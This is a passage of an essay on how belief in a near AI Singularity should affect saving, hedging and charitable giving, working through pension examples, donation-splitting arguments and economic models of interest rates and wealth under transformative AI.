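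The test is flawed because people act on all their beliefs and wishes together, so refusing castration doesn't show that someone doubts the Singularity. The men in the study were patients in a mental institution, and one reader suspected in the comments that the institution had been killing patients through abuse or neglect and letting the castrated ones leave. Someone who shares that suspicion can refuse the operation without being any less sure of the Singularity. So can someone who thinks castration is too great a sacrifice.

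### When belief and conduct disagree

If the forty-year-old allows for all this and still finds that her savings don't fit her 90% confidence, she can change either her behavior or her belief.

The case for acting on the belief is that if her best estimate is 90%, a plan that tacitly assumes 5% will serve her worse by her own standards. Fox says that people who learn about the Singularity and then ignore it in their planning have only been entertaining themselves, like fans who memorise the details of Star Trek. A commenter on *Belief in belief vs internalization* describes a maintenance man who read a pressure gauge correctly but failed to work out what the reading meant. The tank he was waiting to empty was down to one pound per square inch, which seemed negligible, so he undid the latches. But the pressure acted on every square inch of a man-sized door, which flew open and killed him.

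A credence of 90% may not be as reliable as a gauge, though. She could make her belief and conduct consistent by changing either one. If she got her 90% from a persuasive book, her habit of saving may be protecting her in case the book is wrong. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed to an essay that treats the failure to internalise beliefs as a defence against the consequences of false ones.

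In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system. As a young man, Alexander found Velikovsky obviously right, then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He went on to read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but whose theories contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. He thinks most people should do the same most of the time, because anyone who accepts every argument they can't refute is easy to swindle. Even the cleverest people he knows don't act on certain arguments they can't answer, such as the argument that we may be living in a computer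 simulation.

To put his reasoning in numbers, suppose the forty-year-old gave a near Singularity a 20% chance before she read a persuasive case for it. If clever writers can make an equally persuasive case for 90% of the true claims of this sort and 90% of the false ones, the case isn't evidence either way, and she should stay at 20%. If they can do it for 90% of the true claims but only 45% of the false ones, her odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and she should go up to 33%. How far she should move depends on how well she can spot a bad argument on this subject. She might be wary of trusting her judgment here, because all three theses about the Singularity have able advocates even though their strong versions conflict.

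A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of eugenics, which he had been researching. He found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Butler may have been right to resist the arguments even if he had no answer to them, though the student admits that Butler may just have been lucky.

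Alexander concedes that people who take arguments seriously, though more likely to become terrorists or cranks, are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. His policy is therefore safe for one person only as long as some other people don't follow it. It also needs an authority to defer to. Archaeology professors agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI experts' forecasts differ by decades. Deferring to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would lower the forty-year-old's confidence from 90% to roughly 40%, but it wouldn't return her to the ordinary assumption that the world of 2050 will be much like today's.

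She may distrust only the arguments whose conclusions she dislikes. One safeguard is to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, whether or not she likes the conclusion. Saving slightly less for a year does little harm if she is wrong. At the other extreme, a commenter on *What hardcore singularity believers should consider doing* recommended opening fifty credit cards in one day, borrowing as much as possible over a few years, and giving the lenders a temporary address. If her reasoning leads her to a plan like this, a single mistake in it could ruin her and cheat the lenders, and she is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a good plan.

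### How far the comparison with prophecy goes

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot argues that prophecies about AI are no different from older ones, and that the warnings matter less as a guide to policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The comparison does hold for sincerity. Nearly all of Camping's followers were certain, and all of them were wrong, so a believer's sacrifices show only how strongly she believes. An AI researcher's lack of retirement savings is no evidence that the Singularity is near. The comparison also holds for people who set a new date each time the old one passes, whatever they base the date on.

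The comparison between AI forecasts and Camping's prediction fails on the evidence. Camping arrived at 2011 partly by dating Noah's flood to 4990 BC and reading seven days in Genesis as seven thousand years. Nothing anyone could have observed before 21 May would have counted against him. A forecast about AI rests partly on measurements, which people can check and find that progress has slowed. To refute such a forecast, a critic has to find a fault in the measurements or in the conclusions people draw from them, not just point out that it resembles an old story.

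Camping's followers also had a reason to be certain that believers in the Singularity lack, because they thought salvation depended on complete faith. Nobody expects the Singularity's benefits to go only to people who were 100% sure it would come, so a believer gives up none of them by being only 60% sure. She may still have a social reason to sound surer than she is, if her friends or her employer admire confidence.

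In some ways the forty-year-old is more like the Adventists than Camping's followers. On average, the Adventists saw about a 40% chance that the Day of Judgment would come in their lifetimes. Spread evenly over forty years, that is less than 0.1% for any four weeks, so they could be sincere and still wait for $7. If the forty-year-old spreads her 90% evenly over twenty years, the chance for the next four weeks is about 0.35%. Even if money became worthless when the Singularity arrived, she should want only about two cents extra for waiting. To detect her belief, the economists would have to offer her a choice between money now and money in twenty years. On the earlier estimate that she has a 41% chance of needing her savings, she should want at least $12.20 then, before interest, in place of $5 now. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the one among Camping's followers, 22 of whom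 chose $5 now over $500 in four weeks.

Camping's followers also had no influence over whether the world would end, whereas the staff of the Singularity Institute thought their work could change the outcome. The LessWrong essay *Believing In* compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a project that needs supporters to succeed. Someone who works at an AI charity for years without building up a pension may believe in its project in this sense. She could do so while giving the project only a 5% chance of success, so her lack of a pension doesn't show that she is confident of a good Singularity.

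## When uncertainty calls for hedging

If the forty-year-old keeps paying into a pension she doesn't expect to need, she may be hedging. Hedging means giving up some gain in the future one expects in order to be better off in futures one thinks less likely. Each payment leaves her less to spend this year, and she expects to get nothing for it, but she makes it because her forecast may be wrong.

Caution can also be justified when waiting gives a donor time to learn more. Suppose a donor wants to give $1,000 to one of two AI research groups with rival approaches. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the older group has the right approach and a 40% chance that the newer one does. The money will do 100 units of good at the right group and none at the other. If she gives to the older group today, the expected good is 60 units. If she will find out within a year which group is right, and the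 delay reduces the good by a fifth, the expected good from waiting is 80 units. The extra 20 units are the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But if she learns nothing during the year, waiting only reduces the expected good from 60 units to 48.

A pension pays out at 65 whether or not she has learned more about the Singularity by then, but it locks her money up. The same money in an ordinary savings account would still protect her, and she could spend it or give it away if the evidence for a near Singularity became much stronger.

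She can pay off $1,000 of credit card debt at 20% interest without deciding how likely the Singularity is. Doing so saves her $200 in the first year in any future where she still has to pay her debts, so it is neither a hedge nor a way of keeping options open.

She might also leave the $1,000 in a current account that pays no interest, because she can't choose between her pension and a charity. This is a poor hedge, since at 2% inflation the money would lose about 40% of its value by the time she is 65. Waiting to keep her options open is reasonable only if she can name something she might learn that would settle the choice.

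### How a 10% chance can decide the matter

People hedge because of diminishing marginal utility. If, as before, equal percentage rises in income add equal amounts of welfare, one unit can represent the welfare gained by doubling a year's spending. The forty-year-old can spend all of her $60,000 this year, or she can spend $55,000 and save $5,000, which will triple by the time she is 65. Spending the last $5,000 adds 0.13 units (the base-2 logarithm of 60/55). Saving it adds nothing if a Singularity provides for her. If none does, and she would otherwise have only $5,000 to live on in her first year of retirement, the extra $15,000 raises that to $20,000, which is two doublings and so adds 2 units.

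| Welfare added by the $5,000 | Provided for at 65 (90%) | Not provided for at 65 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| She spends it now | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| She saves it | 0 | 2.00 |

Saving has an expected value of 0.1 × 2, or 0.20 units, and spending is worth 0.13, so she should save even though she is 90% sure that the money will be wasted.

Now suppose she will have a state pension of $25,000 whatever happens. The savings would take her from $25,000 to $40,000, which adds only 0.68 units, and a 10% chance of that is worth 0.07. She should spend the money. Her credence is 90% in both cases, but the pension would leave her much less poor if she turned out to be wrong.

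Hedging is worthwhile when the probability of the unlikely future is greater than what the hedge gives up divided by what it would add in that future. With $5,000 to fall back on, she should save the money if the chance of needing it is above about 6% (0.13 ÷ 2). With $25,000, the threshold is about 19%. On the earlier estimate, she has a 41% chance of needing her savings, so she should save in either case.

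Some people would save even with the $25,000 and a 10% chance. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that a rational person may be risk-avoidant, meaning that she cares more about what happens in bad outcomes than in good ones. In one of Buchak's examples, an 80% chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts as only 64%, and a 40% chance of doing even better counts as 16%, so the person in effect squares the probabilities. If the forty-year-old does the same, her 90% chance of being provided for counts as 81%, which leaves a weight of 19% on the bad case. Saving is then worth 0.129 units and spending 0.126, so she should save, though only by a small margin. Under the standard theory, which weights each outcome by its probability alone, this is a mistake.

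### Why a small donor has less reason to hedge

Suppose she also has $10,000 to give away, and thinks an AI safety charity is probably a better cause than a malaria charity but isn't sure. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that a donor who cares about the people she is helping should give everything to the cause she thinks best. By his argument, she should give all $10,000 to the AI safety charity instead of $5,000 to each.

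Suppose each charity has $50 million a year, and another $1,000 does 10 units of good at the AI charity and 8 at the malaria charity. As the AI charity grows, it runs short of good projects, so every extra $500,000 reduces the good that another $1,000 does there by 1%. Her whole $10,000 gift reduces it by 0.02%, from 10 units to 9.998. Her last $1,000 therefore still does more good there than her first $1,000 would do at the malaria charity. Giving everything to the AI charity does about 100 units of good, while splitting the money evenly does about 90.

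*The one charity theorem* makes the argument general. Let U(x, y) be the good done when the two charities have x and y dollars, and let a and b be her gifts to them. If the gifts are small and U is smooth, then

U(x + a, y + b) ≈ U(x, y) + a·Uₓ + b·Uᵧ

where Uₓ and Uᵧ are the good that one more dollar does at each charity. Since a + b is fixed at $10,000, she does the most good by giving it all to the charity with the higher rate. Being unsure how well the charities work doesn't change this, because the uncertainty is already part of the rates. A charity with an even chance of doing 20 units or nothing counts as 10.

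She has more reason to hedge with her pension than with her donations, because $15,000 would quadruple her income in a bad year, while $10,000 adds only 0.02% to a charity's budget. If the AI charity achieves nothing, other donors will still have paid for malaria treatment.

Landsburg has a thought experiment for people who still want to split their giving between charities. A donor plans to give first to CARE, which fights starvation, and then to the American Cancer Society. If she heard that a stranger had just given to CARE, she would still send her first gift there. So it is odd for her to switch to the American Cancer Society because she has just given to CARE herself. Landsburg suspects that people split their gifts to feel good about giving. A 2008 Econlib post argues that even these donors have a reason to look for the best charity, because they will feel good only if they believe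 their money makes the world better.

The theorem doesn't cover every case. If two small projects each need exactly $5,000 more to start, she should fund both, though she would have to know what everyone else will give. If a charity is tiny, her gift alone may use up its best opportunities. Buchak adds another exception for charities that depend on each other, such as one that diagnoses a disease and another that cures it.

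### Large funders, uncertain values and unreliable odds

In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), Ozy and Scott debated whether donors should spread their money. Scott thinks people confuse two reasons to diversify: disaster aversion, which leads investors to diversify to avoid ruin, and low-hanging fruit, which leads donors to diversify because the best opportunities in one place run out. Whether they run out depends on how much a donor has to give.

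A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars quickly runs out of the best giving opportunities in one area. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might do only twice as much good. The last nine-tenths of the money would then do only as much good as the first tenth, so each extra dollar would achieve, on average, a ninth as much. A cause that looked half as good at the start would then be a much better place for the next dollar.

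In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016), who was then running the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a broader case for dividing the money. Worldview diversification means giving on the basis of several sets of values and assumptions that a funder finds plausible, instead of only its favourite. Besides citing diminishing returns, he argued that if people with different values had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would end up rich, they would probably agree that whoever did should share some of the money among the others' causes. He also pointed to option value, since a funder with staff in many fields can move its money when its views change. According to Good Ventures, Karnofsky himself had changed his mind on three key issues, which greatly altered how promising he found certain causes.

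The forty-year-old's $10,000 doesn't run into diminishing returns, and she has no staff to keep ready. But she may well be unsure of her values. In Karnofsky's example, some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, while others think a chicken matters at least 1–10% as much. If she thinks 0% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 5%, so a chicken charity is the better choice if it helps more than twenty chickens for every person she could help instead. Either way, all of her money goes to one charity.

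A small donor has a reason to split her giving between the two moral views only if she thinks they share no scale on which she could average them. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* takes this position but grants that it is controversial. The organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each view, and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard. A small donor can do the same if she accepts this too.

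She might instead distrust her own probabilities. Suppose one charity's work is useful only if AI arrives before 2040 and another's only if it arrives later, and $10,000 does 100 units of good at the right one. If she can only put the chance of early arrival between 30% and 70%, the expected good of giving everything to either charity is between 30 and 70 units. Splitting the money evenly does 50 units of good no matter when AI arrives. An ambiguity-averse person, Buchak's term for someone who dislikes unknown odds, gives more weight to the low end of the range. If she gives it three-quarters of the weight, an undivided gift counts as 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70, or 40 units, which is less than 50, so she should split.

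This works because the two chances must add up to 100%, so if one is lower than she thinks, the other is higher. Buchak shows that when the chances don't constrain each other, as might be true of AI safety and malaria, splitting doesn't reduce the ambiguity and she has no reason to do it. The argument also doesn't apply to someone with a firm belief. If her range for early arrival is 80% to 95%, a gift to the first charity is worth at least 80, well above the 50 from splitting.

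People disagree about whether donors may avoid risk with money meant for others. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that they may not. He thinks people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when a choice affects others, and that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations between charities apply to large grantmakers. His view seems right for most gifts. A donor who hedges may like knowing that some of her money surely did some good, but her giving then does less expected good for the people it is meant to help.

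Even a risk-avoidant donor often shouldn't split her giving between charities. Buchak considers someone who can give $200 and expects everyone else's gifts to favour charity A over charity B by at least that much. If she cares about the total good done, not just the good her own money does, she should give the whole $200 to B. The public has in effect given too much to A, and her gift partly corrects that.

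### The donor who emptied a bank account

In December 2010, readers of LessWrong argued about how much money donors should keep for themselves and whether they should split their donations. *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* announced that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a software company, would match up to $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute until 20 January 2011. One reader had just given $2,700, "the current balance of my bank account". Another asked how the donor would cope with an emergency and whether it was generally rational for people to give the institute all their savings.

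The donor had no debts, a secure job with health insurance, a credit card with a high limit, significant savings in stocks and bonds, and family and friends who would help in a catastrophe. Emptying one account to make the gift therefore barely weakened the donor's hedge against disaster.

One commenter defended giving everything in the case of an imaginary John, who has a reliable job and an overdraft but nothing else to fall back on. The commenter assumed a 3% chance that John would lose his job within the year, and valued the gift at 27 units if he kept the job and the result at −300 if he lost it. The expected value of giving is then 0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300, or 17.2 units. The commenter counted 1 unit for the money's growth if John kept it, giving an expected value of 0.97 × 1, or 0.97 units. On these figures, losing the job would have to be about 31 times as bad as the gift is good before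 John should keep the money.

His opponent answered that most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse than that. Someone else asked whether a person who thinks giving the institute $10,000 does more good than saving a child's life would let a handful of children die to protect a credit rating. The opponent replied that John might never recover from an eviction, and would then never make the larger gifts he could have made later.

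A better objection is that John could give the money later, rather than now or never. Suppose he keeps it for a year and then gives it if he still has his job. On the commenter's own figures, this is worth 0.97 × 27, or 26.2 units, minus whatever good is lost by waiting. So he should give at once only if waiting a year would lose more than about a third of the good. A year later, the same calculation would favor waiting again. In practice, the $2,700 becomes a permanent reserve and he gives from later earnings, which is close to what the opponent recommended.

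The matching offer could have changed this. Gifts made after 20 January would no longer be matched dollar for dollar, so waiting might halve a gift's value. But the campaign reached its full $125,000, so if John had waited, another donor might well have used up the match.

One commenter on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* was holding off on donating for the option value. He doubted that the institute's approach would produce safe AI but respected the people working there. He strongly suspected that he would be better informed later, so he planned to earn interest on his money until then. Waiting is reasonable if he would actually have donated once the evidence was good enough. Someone who expects the Singularity soon should be less patient, because her money may have only a few years to make a difference.

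A reader who had sent $15 each to the institute and two other charities said that he understood Landsburg's argument but felt more comfortable diversifying. Another commenter suggested that a donor might trust herself to find the best three charities but suspect that her choice of which to rank first would be swayed by clever marketing. In that case splitting her donation among the three does no harm, though picking one of them at random would do as much good on average.

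The most interesting reply was that donors who reason alike will act alike. Suppose 1,000 people reason exactly as the forty-year-old does and together give $10 million to the AI charity. Its figure falls by 1% for every $500,000, so their gifts lower it from 10 to 8, level with the malaria charity. If there were 2,000 of them, they would do more good by dividing their gifts between the two charities. But this applies only if they all decide at once. As another reader pointed out, people who give later can see that a charity already has plenty of money and give elsewhere.

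### Near-certainty and excuses

A person who is almost certain may have little or no reason to hedge. In the pension example with $5,000 to fall back on, she should save about $3,900 of this year's income if she has a 10% chance of needing the money, but only about $1,300 if the chance is 5%. A dollar saved triples by the time she is 65, and each dollar would then matter twelve times as much to her, because she would be living on $5,000 instead of $60,000. The first dollar saved is therefore worth 36 times as much to her in that future as it is now. If the chance of that future is below one in 36, or about 2.8%, she should save nothing.

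The objection is correct for people who are certain enough. Nearly all of Camping's followers in the experiment were so sure of the prophecy that, by their own odds, such a hedge wasn't worth its price. But the poorer she would be without savings, the surer she must be to justify not saving. If she would have only $1,000 to live on, she should save something unless the chance of needing it is below about 0.6%. That chance includes the possibility that the singularity arrives on time but doesn't provide for her.

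Others suspect that "hedging" is an excuse for changing nothing. A believer who saves what she would have saved anyway can always say she is allowing for the chance of being wrong. In the same example, she should save about $29,000 this year if she is certain to need the money, a large sum because one year's saving has to pay for a whole year of retirement. She should save about $16,000 if the chance is 41%, and about $3,900 if it is 10%. So hedging can't explain why someone who sees only a 10% chance of needing her savings hasn't cut them at all.

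If she puts the chance of a Singularity at 41%, she should still save more than half as much as someone who expects none, so her belief may justify only a fairly small change in her habits. She can check whether she is making excuses by writing down how much she would save if her estimate fell to 20%, and then saving that amount if it does.

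## Whether to save for retirement

In her calculations so far, the forty-year-old has assumed that her savings will either help her as much as a pension normally would or not at all. If that is right, expecting a Singularity can only be a reason to save less. But some people who expect one think she should save more, because AI may end her wages and leave her to live on what she owns.

### Musk's advice and the replies to it

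Elon Musk said in January 2026 that savings for retirement in ten or twenty years "won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks they will produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, so how well people live will no longer depend on what they earn or save. He admits he is more optimistic than most, and he worries that people will lose their sense of purpose once their jobs don't matter.

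In July, Elon Musk told The Economist that money would be irrelevant by 2036. He argued that people want money only for goods and services, and that machines will supply more of both than anyone can use. In *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, agreed with the prediction, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla had warned in 2024 that AI could enrich a small elite and leave everybody else insecure. He wants governments to pay everyone a universal basic income, but he doesn't predict that they will. Both men have a lot of money in AI and gain when the public expects great things of it.

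Khosla's condition matters a great deal to the forty-year-old, who thinks there is a 70% chance that the wealth from a good Singularity will reach people who own nothing. Musk advises people as if that chance were 100%.

Schrager, an economics columnist, described two hopeful futures in her reply and thought people would need savings in both. In one, AI resembles the railways and electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. In the other, AI speeds up innovation and may cure cancer. People live longer, so they have more years to pay for, and human carers probably charge more. She also described a disappointing future, in which the data centres don't pay off and the stock market takes years to recover. She conceded that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone,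 but didn't think anyone should plan their retirement around that possibility.

This is a good answer to anyone who feels certain, but a weaker one to someone who is 90% sure of the world Musk describes, because Schrager leaves that world out. In both of her hopeful futures, people still pay other people to look after them. A believer would say that machines will do this work too, and Schrager replies that robot companions sound grim. They may be, but a bigger pension would not obviously improve a lonely old age with free robots.

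Some things would stay scarce even in Musk's world. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, lists land on Earth, influence over laws, and "intelligent matter", meaning brains or whatever replaces them. He argues that if people can make themselves smarter by adding intelligent matter, some will always want more, so even a vast supply will have a price. This is a convincing argument that money would survive, but a weaker one for having a pension, since retired people can live well without political influence or extra intelligence. They would still need homes, though, and those require land.

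She could also wait ten years to see whether Musk is right. Suppose she would normally save 15% of her $60,000, or $9,000 a year, which at a return of 4.5% would grow to about $401,000 by the time she is 65. If she saves nothing until she is 50, she will then have to save about $19,300 a year, or 32% of her income, to reach the same amount. She could just about manage this if she still has her job. But if she has lost her job to AI by then and the riches have gone to other people, she can't catch up.

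### Reasons to save more

Fox noticed in 2011 that people who take the Singularity seriously give each other opposite advice about money. He complained that knowledge which leads to contradictory conclusions is worse than useless. His complaint is too harsh, because the advisers disagree about whether money will still matter and who will get it. Fox himself advised believers in accelerating change to invest heavily before other investors catch on, unless they expect everybody to become rich.

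A longer life is one reason to save more. Savings that would last 25 years won't last a hundred, so she would need enough to live mainly on the interest. Fox points out that she would probably also stay healthy longer and could keep working, but this helps only if there is still work for her to do.

Fox also suggested buying an annuity, which pays an income for life, before insurance companies realise how long people are going to live. She would profit if she alone lived to 150, but the company might go bankrupt if all its customers did. According to Fox, Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, told a conference in 2007 to choose investments that do well at the extremes, such as insurance companies, which make large profits in good times and which governments would have to rescue in a disaster. His advice partly conflicts with hers, because a sudden increase in lifespans would hurt a company that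 had sold a lot of annuities.

The more serious argument is about wages. Money can't easily buy ability today because gifted people are scarce and hard to recognise, and many won't work at any price on things they don't care about. If companies can copy an AI that does the same work and hire it by the hour, money will buy ability directly. People who have only their labour to sell would then lose both their wages and their bargaining power. Governments that no longer depend on their work or taxes may also have less reason to look after them.

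The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develop this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that because rich people save more and earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute wealth or a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. As people accumulated hammers, each hammer became less valuable and each worker more valuable. If machines can replace the workers, this limit on inequality disappears. Patel summarises the result as the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies.

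The argument depends on two claims that Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates. The first is that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and the second is that only a worldwide progressive tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. The first could be true without wages falling. If the economy grew a thousandfold while labour's share dropped from 60% to 0.6%, total wages would still be ten times what they are now, and workers would be much better off than their parents, though far behind the owners of capital.

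The prospect of owning galaxies is also a poor reason to pay into a pension. The winners Patel describes are patient, meaning that they and their heirs keep reinvesting, so they don't include someone who plans to spend her savings between 65 and 90. Her concern is whether she might be poor, and an economy that rich could keep everyone in comfort with a very small tax. So the case for saving more depends mostly on the chance that no government levies one.

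### How much to save if savings may not matter

A two-period model shows how much a saver should cut her savings if she doubts they will matter. She earns all her income in the first period and lives on her savings in the second. The savings matter with probability q. If they don't, she is either provided for or dead. Economists measure her dislike of risk with a number, γ (gamma), which describes how fast an extra dollar gains value as she gets poorer. When her spending halves, an extra dollar becomes 2^γ times as valuable. Its value doubles at γ = 1, the setting used in the earlier examples, and rises eightfold at γ = 3.

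If her return on savings just makes up for her impatience, the best plan is

saving ÷ spending = q^(1/γ)

Suppose she has a one in ten chance of needing her savings (q = 0.1). She should then save until a dollar would be worth ten times as much to her in the future where she needs it as it is now. At γ = 1, she reaches that point when she would have 10% as much to live on in that future as she has today. At γ = 3, she reaches it at about 46%, so a risk-averse person should still save a lot.

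If she were certain to need her savings, she would divide her income equally between the two periods and save 50%. At q = 0.1, she should save 9% if γ is 1 and 32% if γ is 3.

For other returns and degrees of patience, she can find her ratio of saving to spending by multiplying the ratio she would choose if she expected no Singularity by q^(1/γ). A simpler rule of thumb from 2025 is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time she retires, and save that percentage of what she would otherwise have saved. The table compares the rule with the formula, using this chance as q, for someone who would normally save half her income and for someone who would normally save 15%.

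| Chance that savings matter | Normally saves | Formula, γ = 1 | Formula, γ = 3 | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9% | 32% | 5% |
| 41% | 50% | 29% | 43% | 21% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.7% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 41% | 15% | 6.7% | 11.6% | 6.2% |

The rule works well for someone with γ = 1 and an ordinary savings rate. For a more cautious person it gives much too little, less than a fifth of the right amount in the bottom-line case of 10% and γ = 3. Its author said that a person who wants to be equally sure of not running out of money should save somewhat more. The rule also counts only the chance that AI arrives late, while the forty-year-old's 41% includes the chance that it arrives on time and doesn't provide for her. With only her 10% chance of a late arrival, the rule would cut her savings from $9,000 a year to $900. The formula with 41% gives about $4,000 if γ is 1 and about $7,000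 if it is 3.

If her employer matches her contributions, she doesn't need the formula. The match is worth taking at almost any credence in a near singularity, provided the employer's money is hers by the time she withdraws it. Taking money out of an American workplace plan early usually costs a 10% penalty on top of income tax. If her employer adds $1,000 to her own $1,000 and she withdraws it all when she changes jobs, she has $1,800 after the penalty, before income tax.

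### Futures in which savings matter more than usual

The formula still assumes that savings are worth either the usual amount or nothing. People who think she should save more are considering a third possibility, that each saved dollar will be worth more to her than in an ordinary retirement. If this has probability p and would make a saved dollar worth m times the usual amount, she should replace q in the formula with q + m × p, where q is now the probability of an ordinary future only.

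The forty-year-old sees a 59% chance that her savings will be useless. The other 41% is split between futures in which she needs an ordinary pension (19%) and a world that gets rich while she does not (nearly 22%). If a dollar is worth the usual amount to her in that last world, a saved dollar is worth on average 0.41 times the usual amount, as before. If it is worth 3.75 times the usual amount there, the average rises to 1, and she should save as much as she would if she had never heard of the Singularity. If it is worth more than that, she should save more than she would have otherwise.

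Early unemployment could make each dollar she saves valuable enough to pass the threshold. Suppose AI ends her wages at 51, so her savings have to last 39 years instead of 25. She then has 36% less to spend each year. At γ = 3, this makes each dollar about 3.8 times as valuable, just over the threshold. At γ = 1, it makes each dollar only 1.56 times as valuable, and she should still save less than usual.

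High returns have the opposite effect. If her savings grow to twice what they would have been, each dollar she saves buys twice as much, but she is also twice as rich when she spends it. At γ = 3, an extra dollar is then worth an eighth as much to her, so the dollar she saved is worth 2 × ⅛, or a quarter, of what it would have been. This would reduce the 3.8 to 0.95. Someone who expects her shares to grow a thousandfold needs only $500 of them to end up with half a million dollars. Huge returns are a reason to save something in a form that will earn them, but for most people they aren't a reason to save more.

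Land is an exception. If everybody's shares double in value, people will bid up the price of land, so her gains won't help her outbid her neighbours. The same is true of political influence. How much she should save for the third kind of future therefore depends partly on whether she wants to live comfortably or to keep her position relative to other people.

### What happens if everyone saves for the Singularity

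When enough people change how much they save, interest rates change too. Economists describe the connection with the Euler equation:

u′(c₀) = β(1 + r) × E[u′(c₁)]

The left side is what one more dollar of spending would be worth to a person today. E[u′(c₁)] is what she expects it to be worth next year, and r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate. β is slightly less than 1 because people care a little less about next year than about today. If the right side is larger, she gains by saving more until the two sides are equal.

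Now suppose everyone expects to be much richer next year. A dollar next year is worth less to them, so they try to save less or to borrow. They can't all borrow from one another, and the interest rate rises until they stop trying. With the same γ as before, the rate comes to roughly

r ≈ ρ + γ × g

where g is the growth they expect and ρ (rho) is their impatience, which includes the chance that they won't be alive. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1.8% a year means an interest rate of 2.8%, and growth of 30% means one of about 31%. The economist James Miller, whom Fox cites, put it less formally: as the Singularity approaches, people will live it up instead of saving, and interest rates will rise.

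*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) added competition between households for wealth. In its model, transformative AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Workers' former income then goes to households according to how much capital each owns on that day. A parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly wealth affects a household's share. At λ = 0, every household gets an AI worker that exactly replaces its own labour. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more of the AI's work, and at λ = 4 it gets 46% more.

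With λ at 0, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3%. With λ at 1, it starts at 9.85% if people believe a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and at 16.34% if they believe one from Metaculus, which puts more probability on the next few years. Raising λ to 4 adds only one or two more percentage points. Thirty-year rates also rise, from 5.7–7.2% to a little over 12%.

In Maresca's model, interest rates rise even though everyone is trying to save, which would normally push them down. Only capital earns a share of the AI's work, so a household that lends its money out gives up that share and wants a high rate in return. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls because there is much more of it. Someone who took this model seriously would own stocks rather than bonds.

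If households all save more to get a larger share of the wealth from AI, their efforts cancel out. Suppose two households own $100,000 each, and AI will bring in $1 million, which they will split in proportion to their wealth. If one saves an extra $20,000, its share rises from 50% to nearly 55%, a gain of about $45,000. If both do, each still gets $500,000 but has given up $20,000 of spending. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma. The households still own the extra capital, so the savings aren't entirely wasted. In a forum post about the paper, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, he points out that this capital would raise later consumption even if the AI never came, and says he doesn't mean to make strong claims about social welfare.

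The households in Maresca's model begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, which he admits is extreme. Real people don't save this much, so an individual who did save to compete for the AI's work could get ahead of the others. But she might not get far, because the model's households all start with equal wealth, while the forty-year-old would be competing with billionaires. At λ = 2, a household with a tenth of another's wealth gets a hundredth as much of the AI's work. Maresca notes that a high λ increases competition among the richest and lowers the stakes for people at the bottom.

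The model also assumes its most important premise, that wealth will affect people's shares. Maresca says this might happen through markets or through politics, but he models neither. If governments gave everyone an equal share, λ would be 0, and his households would run down their savings for the first five to twelve years. The same equations can therefore support either Musk's advice or the advice to save as much as possible, depending on the value of λ, which is largely a matter of the politics that Khosla was worried about.

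### Shares in AI companies as insurance

If she fears that AI will take her wages, she might buy shares in the companies that would profit from it. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, calculates what these shares would be worth as insurance. Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface and most of one appendix. He warns in the preface that one of the paper's results, about when households would want to block AI, is wrong as it stands. The share-price calculations don't rely on that result.

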